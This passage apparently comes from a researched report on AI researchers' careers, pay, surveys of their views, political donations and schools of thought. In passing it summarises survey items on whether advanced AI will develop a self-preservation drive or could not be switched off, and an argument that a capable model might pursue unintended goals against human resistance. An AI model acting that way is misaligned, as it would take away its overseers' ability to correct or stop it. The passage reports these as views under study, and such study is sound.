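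In the ICLR comparison, having one paper accepted raised an author's chance of moving to a top company by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers, whose chance of joining one of the conference's sponsors within three years also rose by 10 points. Referees' scores are a rough measure of quality, so the accepted papers may have been a little better than the rejected ones they were compared with. Still, recruiters appear to use academic publications to find talent early. Companies therefore rely on open publication even if they later restrict what their own staff publish.

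These data end before the pay race of 2025. Sternlicht (2025) reported in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* that by June of that year technology companies were offering new AI PhDs high six-figure and sometimes seven-figure salaries. Students with such offers have a good deal of bargaining power before they have worked anywhere, but little experience of whether labs keep their promises.

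### The professors who left in 2026

In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, a 38-year-old mathematician at the University of Toronto, won his field's most prestigious award and minutes later announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. Tiku (2026) treats his move as the latest in a series of such hires in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*. Since May, Google had hired the economist Alexander Imas from the University of Chicago, and Anthropic had hired Chad Jones from Stanford and Anton Korinek from the University of Virginia. All three study how AI will affect jobs and growth.

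Computer scientists left as well. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind in March, and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta in July. The physicist Maissam Barkeshli went to Anthropic the same month. The Information reported these moves, and 张 summarises its reporting in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Anthropic has also been hiring philosophers, including one from the University of Texas at Austin, according to The Atlantic. Such moves are common enough that "I'm joining Anthropic" has become a running joke among academics.

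The Atlantic counted more than 80 current and former professors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. This is almost certainly too low, because outsiders cannot easily identify professors who consult for a lab, work there part-time or have not announced a new post, and the count leaves out every other company. Some of those counted may have left their universities years ago, so the figure does not mean that 80 professors left in 2026.

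Eighty professors is a small number compared with how many researchers ordinarily leave. At the early-2020s rate of 3.4% a year, about 400 of the roughly 12,000 academics in the Census-linked study would leave annually. Most of those who left were young, and few can have been famous. The professors matter because they train students, governments ask their advice, and the public tends to regard them as independent. Tiku points out that a company that hires one gets some of the authority of an outside expert. This gives professors leverage that a talented engineer doesn't have, because if they resigned publicly, the company would lose the reputation it hired them for.

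Tsimerman and the three economists are all on leave from their universities, so they can go back. This makes it easier for them to quit on principle than for a colleague who gave up a university post. They may not go back, though. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues who are on leave at AI labs to stay there, because returning to research with a few students and very little equipment would be so hard.

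The choice of economists may also be a case of sorting. According to Tiku, all three had published work on the potential economic benefits of highly advanced AI before a company hired them. They could still be critical, since an economist can study a technology's benefits and worry about who will receive them.

A company may influence academics it hasn't hired. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Tiku that most people on his old floor at MIT had some idea that they might one day work for Anthropic, and that this can narrow what researchers study and recommend. If he is right, employment records make the line between academic and industry researchers look clearer than it is. Not everyone is tempted to leave academia, and *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026) gives the views of some who stayed. Universities are also recruiting in at least one of these fields. *Universities Are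 on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) reports rapidly growing demand for the few academics who specialise in the philosophy of AI, in an otherwise bleak market for the humanities.

### The few hundred people labs bid for

The highest-paid 1 per cent of the 22,500 industry researchers in the Census-linked study, or 225 people, each earned at least $1.94 million a year at the end of the period. Meta has since reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*). That is $62.5 million a year, more than twenty times the $1.94 million threshold even after inflation. The researcher had co-founded a start-up that trained AI systems to use computers, and the size of the offer probably depended more on that work than on anything the study measures.

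The closest data on this group covers the top 10% of earners in industry. Their median age is 41, compared with 37 for all industry researchers, and only 12% are women. But the top 10% still includes more than 2,000 people, and the pay data predates ChatGPT. Looking for the most wanted people only among those who have published papers may also be misleading, since an engineer who knows how to keep a training run going on tens of thousands of chips may never have written one and so wouldn't be among the 42,000.

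These records don't include researchers' opinions, and the changes in age, sex and birthplace are too small for us to infer much from them about how opinions have changed. If women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to favour strict regulation of AI, the rise in their share of industry researchers from 19% to 23% would increase overall support among those researchers by 0.8 points. If the same gap existed between researchers born in America and those born elsewhere, the change in their shares would move overall support by just over one point.

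The shift from universities to companies is larger. If academics and industry researchers differ by 20 points because their jobs shaped their views, moving a fifth of the field into industry changes the field's average opinion by 4 points. If they differ only because people with different views end up in different jobs, the average doesn't change.

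## Surveys of how academic and industry researchers differ on risk, regulation and trust in companies

Recruitment puts pressure on a company only if the people it wants to hire disagree with it. In the best-known American survey, academic researchers were much more likely than industry researchers to distrust AI companies. Other surveys have found the two groups' views much closer on catastrophic risk, weapons and the use of public data.

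### Confidence in companies and governments

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an online survey of 1,013 people living in the United States who had been authors or presenters at one or more of 21 AI conferences. They responded between August and October 2024. The conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research. Pew did not weight the answers because nobody knows the true make-up of the profession, so the results describe only the people who responded.

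Pew asked AI experts how confident they were that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Among those at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups had similar confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively (53% of all the experts had little or none), so academics don't seem to be more suspicious of institutions in general.

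The 21-point gap is too large to be chance. The figure for all experts was 55%, which suggests that about a quarter of them, or 240 people, worked in industry, if those employed elsewhere answered like the average. The margin of error on the gap is then about 7 points.

Pew's question did not name a company, so an academic may have been thinking of Meta while an Anthropic employee was thinking of Anthropic. Someone with a low opinion of the industry may also trust the one lab they are willing to join. We therefore can't conclude that 60% of academics would be hard to recruit.

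In 2019, Zhang and colleagues did ask about companies by name, and found no such gap between academic and industry researchers. Their 524 respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine-learning conferences. Each rated how much they trusted five randomly selected organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

| Average trust, 2019 | Academic researchers | Industry researchers |
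|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.55 | 1.21 |
| DeepMind | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 1.54 |
| Google | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| Apple | 1.18 | 0.87 |
| Amazon | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Facebook | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| US government | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| European Union | 2.06 | 1.88 |
| Scientific associations | 2.17 | 1.77 |

Average trust across the seven companies was 1.20 among academics and 1.09 among industry researchers, so industry researchers were if anything slightly less trusting. Only 19 to 38 industry researchers rated each company, so their figure for any single company is unreliable. But a gap as wide as Pew's should still appear in the average across all seven. When Zhang and colleagues controlled for sex, country and the organisation being rated, type of employer made no significant difference to trust.

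Academics may have lost confidence in companies between 2019 and 2024. When Zhang and colleagues did their survey, OpenAI had only just announced that it would take investors' money, and ChatGPT was three years away. Pew, unlike Zhang and colleagues, also surveyed people from conferences on ethics and policy. And at least 15% of Zhang and colleagues' respondents had both a university and a company post, so they count in both groups and make the two look more alike. I would not favor any of these explanations over the others on this evidence.

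### What researchers worry about most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London, is probably the largest survey of AI researchers. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people picked at random from those who had posted AI papers online since 2020. They analysed 4,260 replies from people in 92 countries. Their response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the replies they analysed came from 4.3% of those invited. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the other 23% worked in companies or the public sector.

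One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which respondents answered in their own words. The team read 3,718 answers and sorted them into 51 categories, putting some answers in two or three. The most common worries were:

- malicious use (10.6%)
- misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%)
- misinformation (8.8%)
- the effect on jobs (7.1%)

Only 3.4% of respondents named existential risk, the danger that advanced AI will do catastrophic or irreversible harm. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share was about the same in academia and industry. At that rate, fewer than 30 industry respondents mentioned it, so a difference of about one percentage point could have gone undetected.

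The 3.4% also depends on how the team defined its categories. It separately counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). A member of the AI safety community might combine all four categories, which would then cover up to 10.4% of answers, about as many as malicious use. That is still a small minority, but it weakens O'Donovan and colleagues' conclusion that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology.

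Some worries did differ by employer. Researchers in companies mentioned hype more often than those in universities (7% against 4%), perhaps because they have to build what their marketing departments promise. They also mentioned jobs slightly more often (9% against 7%). Almost no company researchers mentioned the environment, compared with 2% of university researchers. Company researchers were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

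O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with British opinion polls from 2023. Only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, against 28% of the public. But from a list of possible harms, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The researchers were spread around the world and the public sample was British, so small differences mean little, although researchers based in Britain gave broadly the same answers as the rest.

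The share of researchers who seem to fear a catastrophe depends heavily on the survey question. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors at machine-learning conferences several times, asking for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of these respondents have put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. In Field's own survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

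The figures of 3%, 40% and 77% can all be right. A researcher may think there is a one in ten chance of disaster and still worry most about misinformation, which is happening now. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they could predict the future, and point out that the group itself focuses on existential risk. Their criticism is fair if the answers are read as forecasts, but less so if they are read as a record of what researchers believe. A lab deciding what to promise recruits would also need to know which worries affect their choice of job.

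### Safety researchers compared with other researchers

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and got 111 responses. Most of the safety researchers among them came from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, which also supported the study. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several statements mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

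| Average agreement | Safety researchers | Academic researchers | Industry researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
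| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Judging by their rounding, the averages come from only 14 industry researchers and seven safety researchers. An average of 14 answers could easily be half a point too high or too low, and every difference between academics and industry researchers is smaller than that. Industry researchers were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time, though with so few of them this may be chance.

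Safety researchers differ from other researchers much more than academic and industry researchers differ from each other. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers are at least 1.7 points away from the other groups on a 1-to-5 scale. Most of that gap was predictable, since people who are not worried about AI rarely apply for AI safety fellowships. Still, Field's results suggest that opinions about catastrophe depend more on a researcher's community than on whether they work for a university or a company. A lab that hires from the safety community should expect disagreement about risk even if the new hire comes from another company.

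Field also tested how well respondents knew the safety literature. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% of all respondents and 70% of academics had at most heard of it. For "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people, 58% of all respondents and 63% of academics had at most heard of the term. Respondents knew the alignment problem itself much better. Safety researchers knew less than the others about some standard machine-learning techniques.

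People who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field infers that some scepticism comes from not having read the literature. This may be true, but people who are already worried have more reason to read it. People who knew about instrumental convergence were also less likely to think the risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation.

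The survey also included a small experiment. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and the fourth an ordinary news article on AI, and then repeated the statements. Their opinions hardly changed. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result gives a lab little reason to think it could settle disagreements with its staff by giving them things to read.

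### Regulation, public data and openness

Pew found that 56% of the experts worried more that the US government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far. About six in ten members of the public felt the same. Two thirds of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. We can't tell from these figures whether researchers would support a particular law, especially one that applied to their own employer.

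The question about training data comes closer to a real dispute, because companies have built their models largely from text and images that other people published. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether companies should be free to use anything publicly available. About a quarter of researchers said yes, while more than 65% wanted creators to be able to refuse, either by withholding permission or by opting out. Support for the stricter rule, explicit permission, was 47% among academics and 43% among industry researchers, not a significant difference. Many industry researchers therefore seem to favour a rule that would make their own work harder.

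Among people who had an opinion, about half of the researchers and half of the British public wanted explicit permission. The public's overall figure was lower, at 37%, because a quarter of the public said they didn't know, compared with 5% of researchers.

Most of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents thought advanced models should be open source, though the survey did not define the term. Zhang and colleagues had asked separately about seven parts of a research project. Of their respondents, 84% said researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Academics favoured sharing trained models somewhat more than industry researchers did (3.54 against 3.05 on a scale from 0 to 5), but the difference was not statistically significant. In the same survey, 59% agreed that institutions should discuss the ethics of potentially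 harmful work before publishing it. In 2019, a lab could have satisfied most researchers while keeping a model private if it described how the model worked, but less easily if it also kept its methods secret.

### Weapons and other military work

In a 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues asked each researcher about two of three military uses of AI. Respondents objected to some uses far more than others.

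| | Opposed | Would resign or threaten to | Academic average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 74% | 31% | −1.31 | −1.29 |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | 41% | 11% | −0.19 | −0.54 |
| Military logistics | 14% | 2% | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The averages are on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). Academic and industry researchers had almost the same averages on weapons and logistics. Industry researchers were more opposed to surveillance than academics were, but with this many comparisons, one such difference could be due to chance.

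Researchers working in the United States also trusted the US military much less than the American public did, rating it 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with the public's 1.56 a year earlier. Of the survey's respondents, 59% supported Google's decision not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse images, while 9% opposed the decision.

A lab that wanted military customers could therefore have expected objections to weapons work from both academic and industry recruits, but few objections to supply-chain work. However, the survey answers are seven years old, and the war in Ukraine has since changed many Europeans' and Americans' views of military technology.

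### Whether and when general AI will arrive

Academics have a reputation for doubting that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near, but there is little survey evidence by sector. Field quotes a median forecast from AI Impacts that AI will exceed human performance by 2061, but AI Impacts' more recent survey, of 2,778 researchers in 2023, put the date at 2047. In a 2025 panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite that result, and found in their own survey that 51% thought AGI was inevitable and 24% did not.

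All of these totals combine academics and industry researchers. Field's small survey separates the two groups, and its academics were, if anything, slightly more likely than its industry researchers to believe that existing methods can produce AGI.

AI has since improved much faster than most of these people expected, especially at programming and mathematics, so the dates from AI Impacts are now useful mainly as a record of opinion before 2025. The AAAI result has also aged, but it concerned a method, and someone who thought scaling was a dead end could still have expected general AI soon by another route. Respondents to both surveys may well have changed their minds.

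In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who thought it was not inevitable, who were more likely to worry about hype). A lab that recruits people who believe in AGI may therefore get both people who want rapid development and people who worry about existential risk or alignment.

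### Who is missing from the samples

"Industry" in these surveys covers everyone from a DeepMind scientist to an engineer who adds a chatbot to a company's software, and few respondents work at frontier labs. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which a panel gives its judgements over several rounds. Only nine of its 272 experts on AI risk said they worked at a frontier AI company, compared with 102 at universities. If three of those nine agreed with a statement, the true share among their colleagues could be anything from about 7% to 70%.

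Interviews suggest that frontier-lab researchers and academics differ on whether AI systems could take over AI research and speed up their own improvement. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 experts. Those at frontier labs regularly discussed the possibility with colleagues, and their superiors encouraged these discussions. The academics were consistently sceptical. The difference may arise because frontier-lab staff know more about the newest systems, joined because they already believed in rapid progress, or picked up the belief at work. The groups were less divided on regulation, since interviewees tended to doubt that "red lines" would work and to prefer rules about transparency.

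Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how common a view is, but they are a reason not to apply the other results to frontier labs. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that the researchers closest to the technology are the most uncertain about it. The researchers in their sample are closer to the technology than the public is, but most are far removed from frontier labs.

Academics and industry researchers also respond to surveys at different rates. About 15% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2023 took part, and academics were about one and a half times as likely to do so as industry researchers. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, about a fifth of respondents had no university post, compared with a third of non-respondents. Too many academics in a sample will distort its overall result. In Census-linked data for 2019, 68% of AI researchers worked outside universities. If industry researchers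 had made up that share of Pew's experts, 46% of the experts would have lacked confidence in companies instead of 55%.

This distorts the comparison between sectors only if, within a sector, people's opinions affect whether they answer. Suppose that half of the academics and half of the industry researchers on Pew's list really lacked confidence in companies. Pew would still have found that 60% of academics lacked confidence if the doubters had been 1.5 times as likely to answer as the others. It would have found 39% among industry researchers if the doubters there had been about two thirds as likely to answer. It seems unlikely that both response patterns occurred at once, but an employee who distrusts the industry may well be reluctant to tell a pollster.

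### Sex, country, seniority and discipline

Among Pew's experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The difference between men and women could therefore explain some of the gap between sectors, but not much, because women's share in the Census-linked data was only 6 points higher in universities than in industry. If women were 27 points more likely than men to distrust companies, matching the gap on AI's effect, their larger share in universities would explain less than 2 points of Pew's 21-point gap.

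In Zhang and colleagues' survey, the country where researchers took their first degree had a clear effect on trust, but their employer did not. Those with a first degree from China rated the organisations about 0.36 higher on the trust scale than those with one from the United States, after adjusting for sex and workplace. Researchers with Chinese degrees also mildly supported work on surveillance (0.21), whereas those with European degrees opposed it (−0.52). In a company that hires from many countries, staff may disagree more with each other about surveillance than they do with academics.

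Seniority is harder to account for. A third of Zhang and colleagues' respondents were doctoral students, compared with a fifth of non-respondents. Surveys count these students as academics, although many will soon work for companies. If Pew's academics include many students, part of the gap is between people who have not yet taken a company job and people who have. That part could arise because people with certain views choose company jobs, or because people change their views after taking them.

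Differences in discipline are the most serious rival explanation for Pew's gap, because the conferences it sampled on social science, identity and ethics probably attract academics who study the harms companies do. If 39% of technical academics distrusted companies, the same share as in industry, and 90% of academics from these other disciplines did, the second group would have to make up about 41% of Pew's academics to produce the whole gap. That seems high, but a smaller share could still explain a good part of it. This explanation would also fit with Zhang and colleagues finding no gap among the technical authors they surveyed.

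### Gaps that appear in more than one survey

The best-supported difference is between men and women. Two other surveys support Pew's results. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, women were twice as likely as men to name bias as their main worry (8% against 4%). In Zhang and colleagues' survey, men rated the priority of safety research about half a point lower than women did on a five-point scale, after controlling for country and employer.

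The evidence for a gap in trust between academics and industry researchers is weaker. O'Donovan and colleagues found that industry researchers think the public worries too much, which points the same way as Pew's finding, but they asked a different question, and the trust ratings from 2019 point slightly the other way. I think the gap is probably real in the United States, and smaller than 21 points among the technical researchers whom labs mostly hire.

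In three surveys, academics and industry researchers were similarly worried about losing control of AI. The same small share of each sector said existential risk worried them most in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, and Field found no clear difference between the sectors on any statement about catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues' respondents rated the importance of keeping AI safe and aligned with human values at 2.36 out of 3 in academia and 2.38 in industry. A professor who joins a company is therefore likely to be more suspicious of its motives than its existing staff are, but probably no more afraid of the technology.

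## Political donations, writings and fieldwork on researchers' politics and philosophies

A political donation costs money, unlike telling a pollster that one distrusts AI companies. In the United States, people who give more than $200 in an election cycle must disclose their occupation and employer. The disclosures show that staff at large technology companies, like university staff, mostly support Democrats, and that some researchers at frontier labs spend heavily on candidates who want to regulate the labs.

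Most researchers do not appear in political donation records, because few people donate and foreign citizens are not allowed to unless they are permanent residents. This rule may exclude many industry AI researchers, since more than half were born abroad.

### Professors and technology workers in 2024

Staff at universities among the hundred largest contributors in education gave $58.1 million to candidates and parties between January 2023 and mid-October 2024, 92.9% of it to Democrats, according to Times Higher Education's *Harris takes lion's share of university staff campaign donations* (2024). The Institute for Governance and Civics (2026) at Florida State University found a similar share, nearly nine dollars in ten, at five large universities.

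Professors look less one-sided in the Washington Examiner's *White-collar workers, blue donors*, which counted only gifts to the two presidential campaigns, their joint committees and the national parties. People who called themselves professors, academics or lecturers gave about 70% of their $27 million to the Democratic side. Staff at Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft split their money in nearly the same way, giving $15.3 million to the Democratic side and $5.8 million to the Republican side (73% to 27%).

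The percentages here are shares of dollars, so a few rich donors can change them a lot. In Fox Business' *Tech heavyweights and rank-and-file divided on Trump vs Harris*, which counts gifts to the candidates' own campaigns, about 90% of the money from Amazon's staff and their families went to Kamala Harris. The Washington Examiner's figure for Amazon is 64%. Party committees accept much larger cheques than campaigns do, which may explain part of the difference. Donors at Meta gave $835,000 to Harris's campaign and $25,000 to Donald Trump's.

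Several famous technology investors and founders backed Trump, including Elon Musk and Marc Andreessen, and eight of the ten largest donors in the country gave mainly to Republicans. But people who listed some kind of executive job gave roughly $120 million to the Democratic side and just over $16 million to the Republican side, the Washington Examiner found. Earlier, in the 2022 midterms, the Republican share among staff at Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta was 15%, slightly higher than in the two previous cycles, according to Pardes and Burke in *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right*.

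A party label covers a wide range of opinion, so David Primo, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, tried to measure how far left faculty donors are. His method places donors near the candidates they give to, so someone who supports the moderate Republican Susan Collins scores as less conservative than someone who supports only Ted Cruz. At 55 leading universities, more than a quarter of faculty had given enough to have a score. In 2024, the typical scored donor was close to Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two of the most left-wing members of Congress. Conservatives may be less willing to donate publicly, which would make faculty seem further left than they are, and Primo agrees that this needs more study.

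Most AI researchers work in technical departments, where politics is less uniform. According to The Washington Stand, a conservative site, Primo found that engineering faculty were among the most politically diverse and the least likely to donate. The National Association of Scholars, an advocacy group critical of universities' politics, reports a lower ratio of registered Democrats to Republicans in science and engineering than in the humanities. The politics of computer science professors are therefore probably closer to those of Google engineers than university-wide totals suggest.

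### What staff at frontier labs paid for in 2026

AI became a campaign issue in the 2026 midterms. Two candidates for Congress, Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in California, had written state laws on frontier labs. Bores lost his primary in June. Rival super PACs, which can raise unlimited money but cannot legally coordinate with a campaign, formed around the issue. Public First backs candidates who favour AI regulation, while Leading the Future wants a national framework in place of state laws.

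By the end of March, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The average was more than $12,500 per donor, so only about 70 people donated, at a company that employs thousands. OpenAI staff gave just over $300,000. The median gift from Anthropic staff was $3,500, the most a person can legally give a candidate for a primary. The same limit applies separately to the general election.

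*OpenAI Employees Dropped More Than $296K on Democrats While Republicans Got Nothing*, from the conservative outlet The Western Journal, gives the party split of donations for the next three months.

| Staff of | Total, April to June 2026 | To Democrats | To Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1,616,000 | 68.8% | 12.9% |
| Google | $608,000 | 72.4% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI | $296,000 | 100% | 0% |
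| Meta | $245,000 | over 65% | 22% |

The remainder presumably went to committees tied to neither party. Google's and Meta's figures include all their staff, not just AI researchers, and single gifts dominate Anthropic's and OpenAI's. One Anthropic researcher gave $500,000, and one $200,000 gift made up two thirds of OpenAI's total. Both gifts went to the same group, which supported Bores. Staff at xAI gave $1,641 between them, too little to draw conclusions from.

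Staff and executives at OpenAI funded opposite sides. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found in federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 that 16 OpenAI employees had given Bores $86,000 and 17 had given Wiener $93,000, while the company's president helped fund the campaign against Bores. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei and five of his employees backed the same group, Public First, with $1 million from him and $2.2 million from them. The companies' own policies also differ. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First's political group in February 2026, while OpenAI told its staff that it would make no such donations (Gold, 2026, *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*).

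Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that these employees have power in the labour market because they are hard to replace. This may explain why OpenAI's staff felt safe opposing their president in public. But 16 or 17 donors are a very small share of OpenAI's staff, and Transformer noted that many of the company's largest donors seem to work on AI safety. It also links the donations to effective altruism, and found threads on LessWrong, an online forum, urging support for the candidates who received the most. (Transformer's main donor, Coefficient Giving, is a large funder of AI safety work.) The donations are therefore better evidence of how well one community organises than of what the average researcher believes.

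Google's staff gave about $196,000 to Bores, Wiener and a third candidate, Manny Rutinel, according to Transformer's *$274,451 in individual donations to AI-related political spending organizations*. Anthropic's much smaller staff gave the same three candidates about $657,000, by Transformer's count. Mission Local found that Google DeepMind employees gave at least $320,000, but one engineer gave $250,000 of that.

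### Founders who accept taxes but oppose regulation

The best study of politics in the technology industry is about its founders. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2019) surveyed wealthy technology entrepreneurs and compared them with other groups, including campaign donors. According to Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, they drew their sample from Crunchbase, a database of companies, and ran the survey in February 2017.

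According to Stanford Graduate School of Business's summary of the findings, the founders were more liberal than all but the most committed progressives on trade, taxation and social issues, but more conservative than most Republicans on regulation. A libertarian would oppose the taxes as well as the regulation, so "libertarian", the usual label for Silicon Valley, only partly fits even the founders.

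Broockman and his co-authors argue that these opinions come partly from general predispositions that people have before they become rich. If so, computer scientists who never start a company may share them. The study is weaker evidence about computer scientists' opinions on AI, because a founder asked about regulation in 2017 would have thought of taxi apps and labour law, not of a model that helps someone make a weapon. Most researchers also do not own the company whose costs a regulation would raise. The researchers who donated in 2026 mostly supported regulating their own industry.

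In *Liberal and Anti-Establishment* (2023), Niels Selling and Pontus Strimling studied the political donations of ordinary technology workers and found that they lean left and favor candidates from outside the party leadership. Programmers and support engineers far outnumber AI researchers in such data, but the result agrees with the party totals for the big companies. It is also a reason to discuss the politics of founders and staff separately.

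### Effective altruists and longtermists

A researcher's party politics is a poor predictor of what they want from an AI company. The competing schools of thought on AI have their own books, institutions and demands.

Many effective altruists are also longtermists, who hold that people in the distant future matter as much as people now, and that there may be far more of them. The philosopher William MacAskill argues for this view in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). If some research lowers the chance of human extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point, it saves, on average, 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive today. If a trillion people could live later, it saves another 100 million lives.

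Critics reply that nobody can measure a change in risk that small, so in the calculation a guess outweighs harms that people can count. Some effective altruists accept this criticism and work on AI anyway, because they think a catastrophe within their lifetimes is likely enough to justify the work.

The movement's main institutions are the Centre for Effective Altruism, the career adviser 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who was also among the largest Democratic donors of 2024.

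Effective altruists ask AI companies to test their models for catastrophic abilities, spend heavily on safety research and hold a model back if the tests go badly. But they may also take jobs at labs they consider dangerous, if they think the people hired in their place would care less about safety. This reasoning makes it easier for labs to recruit effective altruists and weakens their threat to leave.

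### Rationalists

The rationalist community began with a theory of how to think, which Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in the late 2000s in a long series of essays on probability, bias and changing one's mind. The essays became the core reading of LessWrong, which he founded in 2009. The community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, though people can care about clear thinking without giving to charity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley is the community's oldest AI organisation.

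Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out the pessimistic case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025):

1. Developers train a model by adjusting it until it behaves well in training, without choosing its goals directly.
2. A model that behaves well in training may have goals that its developers never intended.
3. If it became much more capable than people, it could pursue those goals against human resistance.
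4. Developers would not get a second attempt after the first serious failure.

They want governments to ban the development of superhuman AI everywhere, a demand that a lab cannot meet by improving its testing team. Opponents mostly dispute the second and fourth steps, arguing that training instils goals more reliably than the argument implies and that weaker models will fail first in ways developers can learn from. Many people on LessWrong agree with the opponents, including some who work at frontier labs.

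The community may have helped the labs get started. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in general AI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical to the decision to found OpenAI.

### Accelerationists

Accelerationists think the greater danger is building AI too slowly. Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) argues that technology is the main source of growth, that growth solves most human problems, and that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI would have prevented. He lists existential risk and tech ethics among the ideas he opposes, so he rejects both the safety and the ethics communities. The more playful version, "effective accelerationism", spread on social media from 2022. Its best-known promoter is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google.

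Accelerationists want companies to build quickly, release widely and resist regulation, because they expect regulation to protect large incumbents from start-ups. The obvious objection is that they count the lives AI would save but not the deaths it might cause.

The school has few academic institutions but a lot of money. Citation Needed attributes $199 million of political spending this cycle to 18 companies connected with AI, 47% of it from Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz. The staff donations to Bores and Wiener are tiny by comparison. Potential investors may therefore push a lab in the opposite direction from its safety researchers.

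### Critical scholars of power and discrimination

Critical scholars start from the people an AI system affects and ask who profits from it, who is harmed by it and who had a say in it. Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) traces AI back to mines, warehouses, low-paid workers who label data, and the mass collection of photographs and text. These scholars see a biased model as a symptom of a deeper problem, and argue that correcting the bias in a face-recognition system may only make it a better tool for the police.

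The school's institutions include the AI Now Institute in New York, the research institute Data & Society, and FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The school's members ask companies to document their training data, pay data workers properly, let affected communities refuse a system, and accept control by regulators and unions. They tend to see companies' voluntary principles as a way of avoiding that control.

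Engineers complain that such demands are hard to build into a model. Critical scholars would answer that some systems should not exist, and that a company's engineers are badly placed to decide which ones.

### Engineers who think talk of general AI is premature

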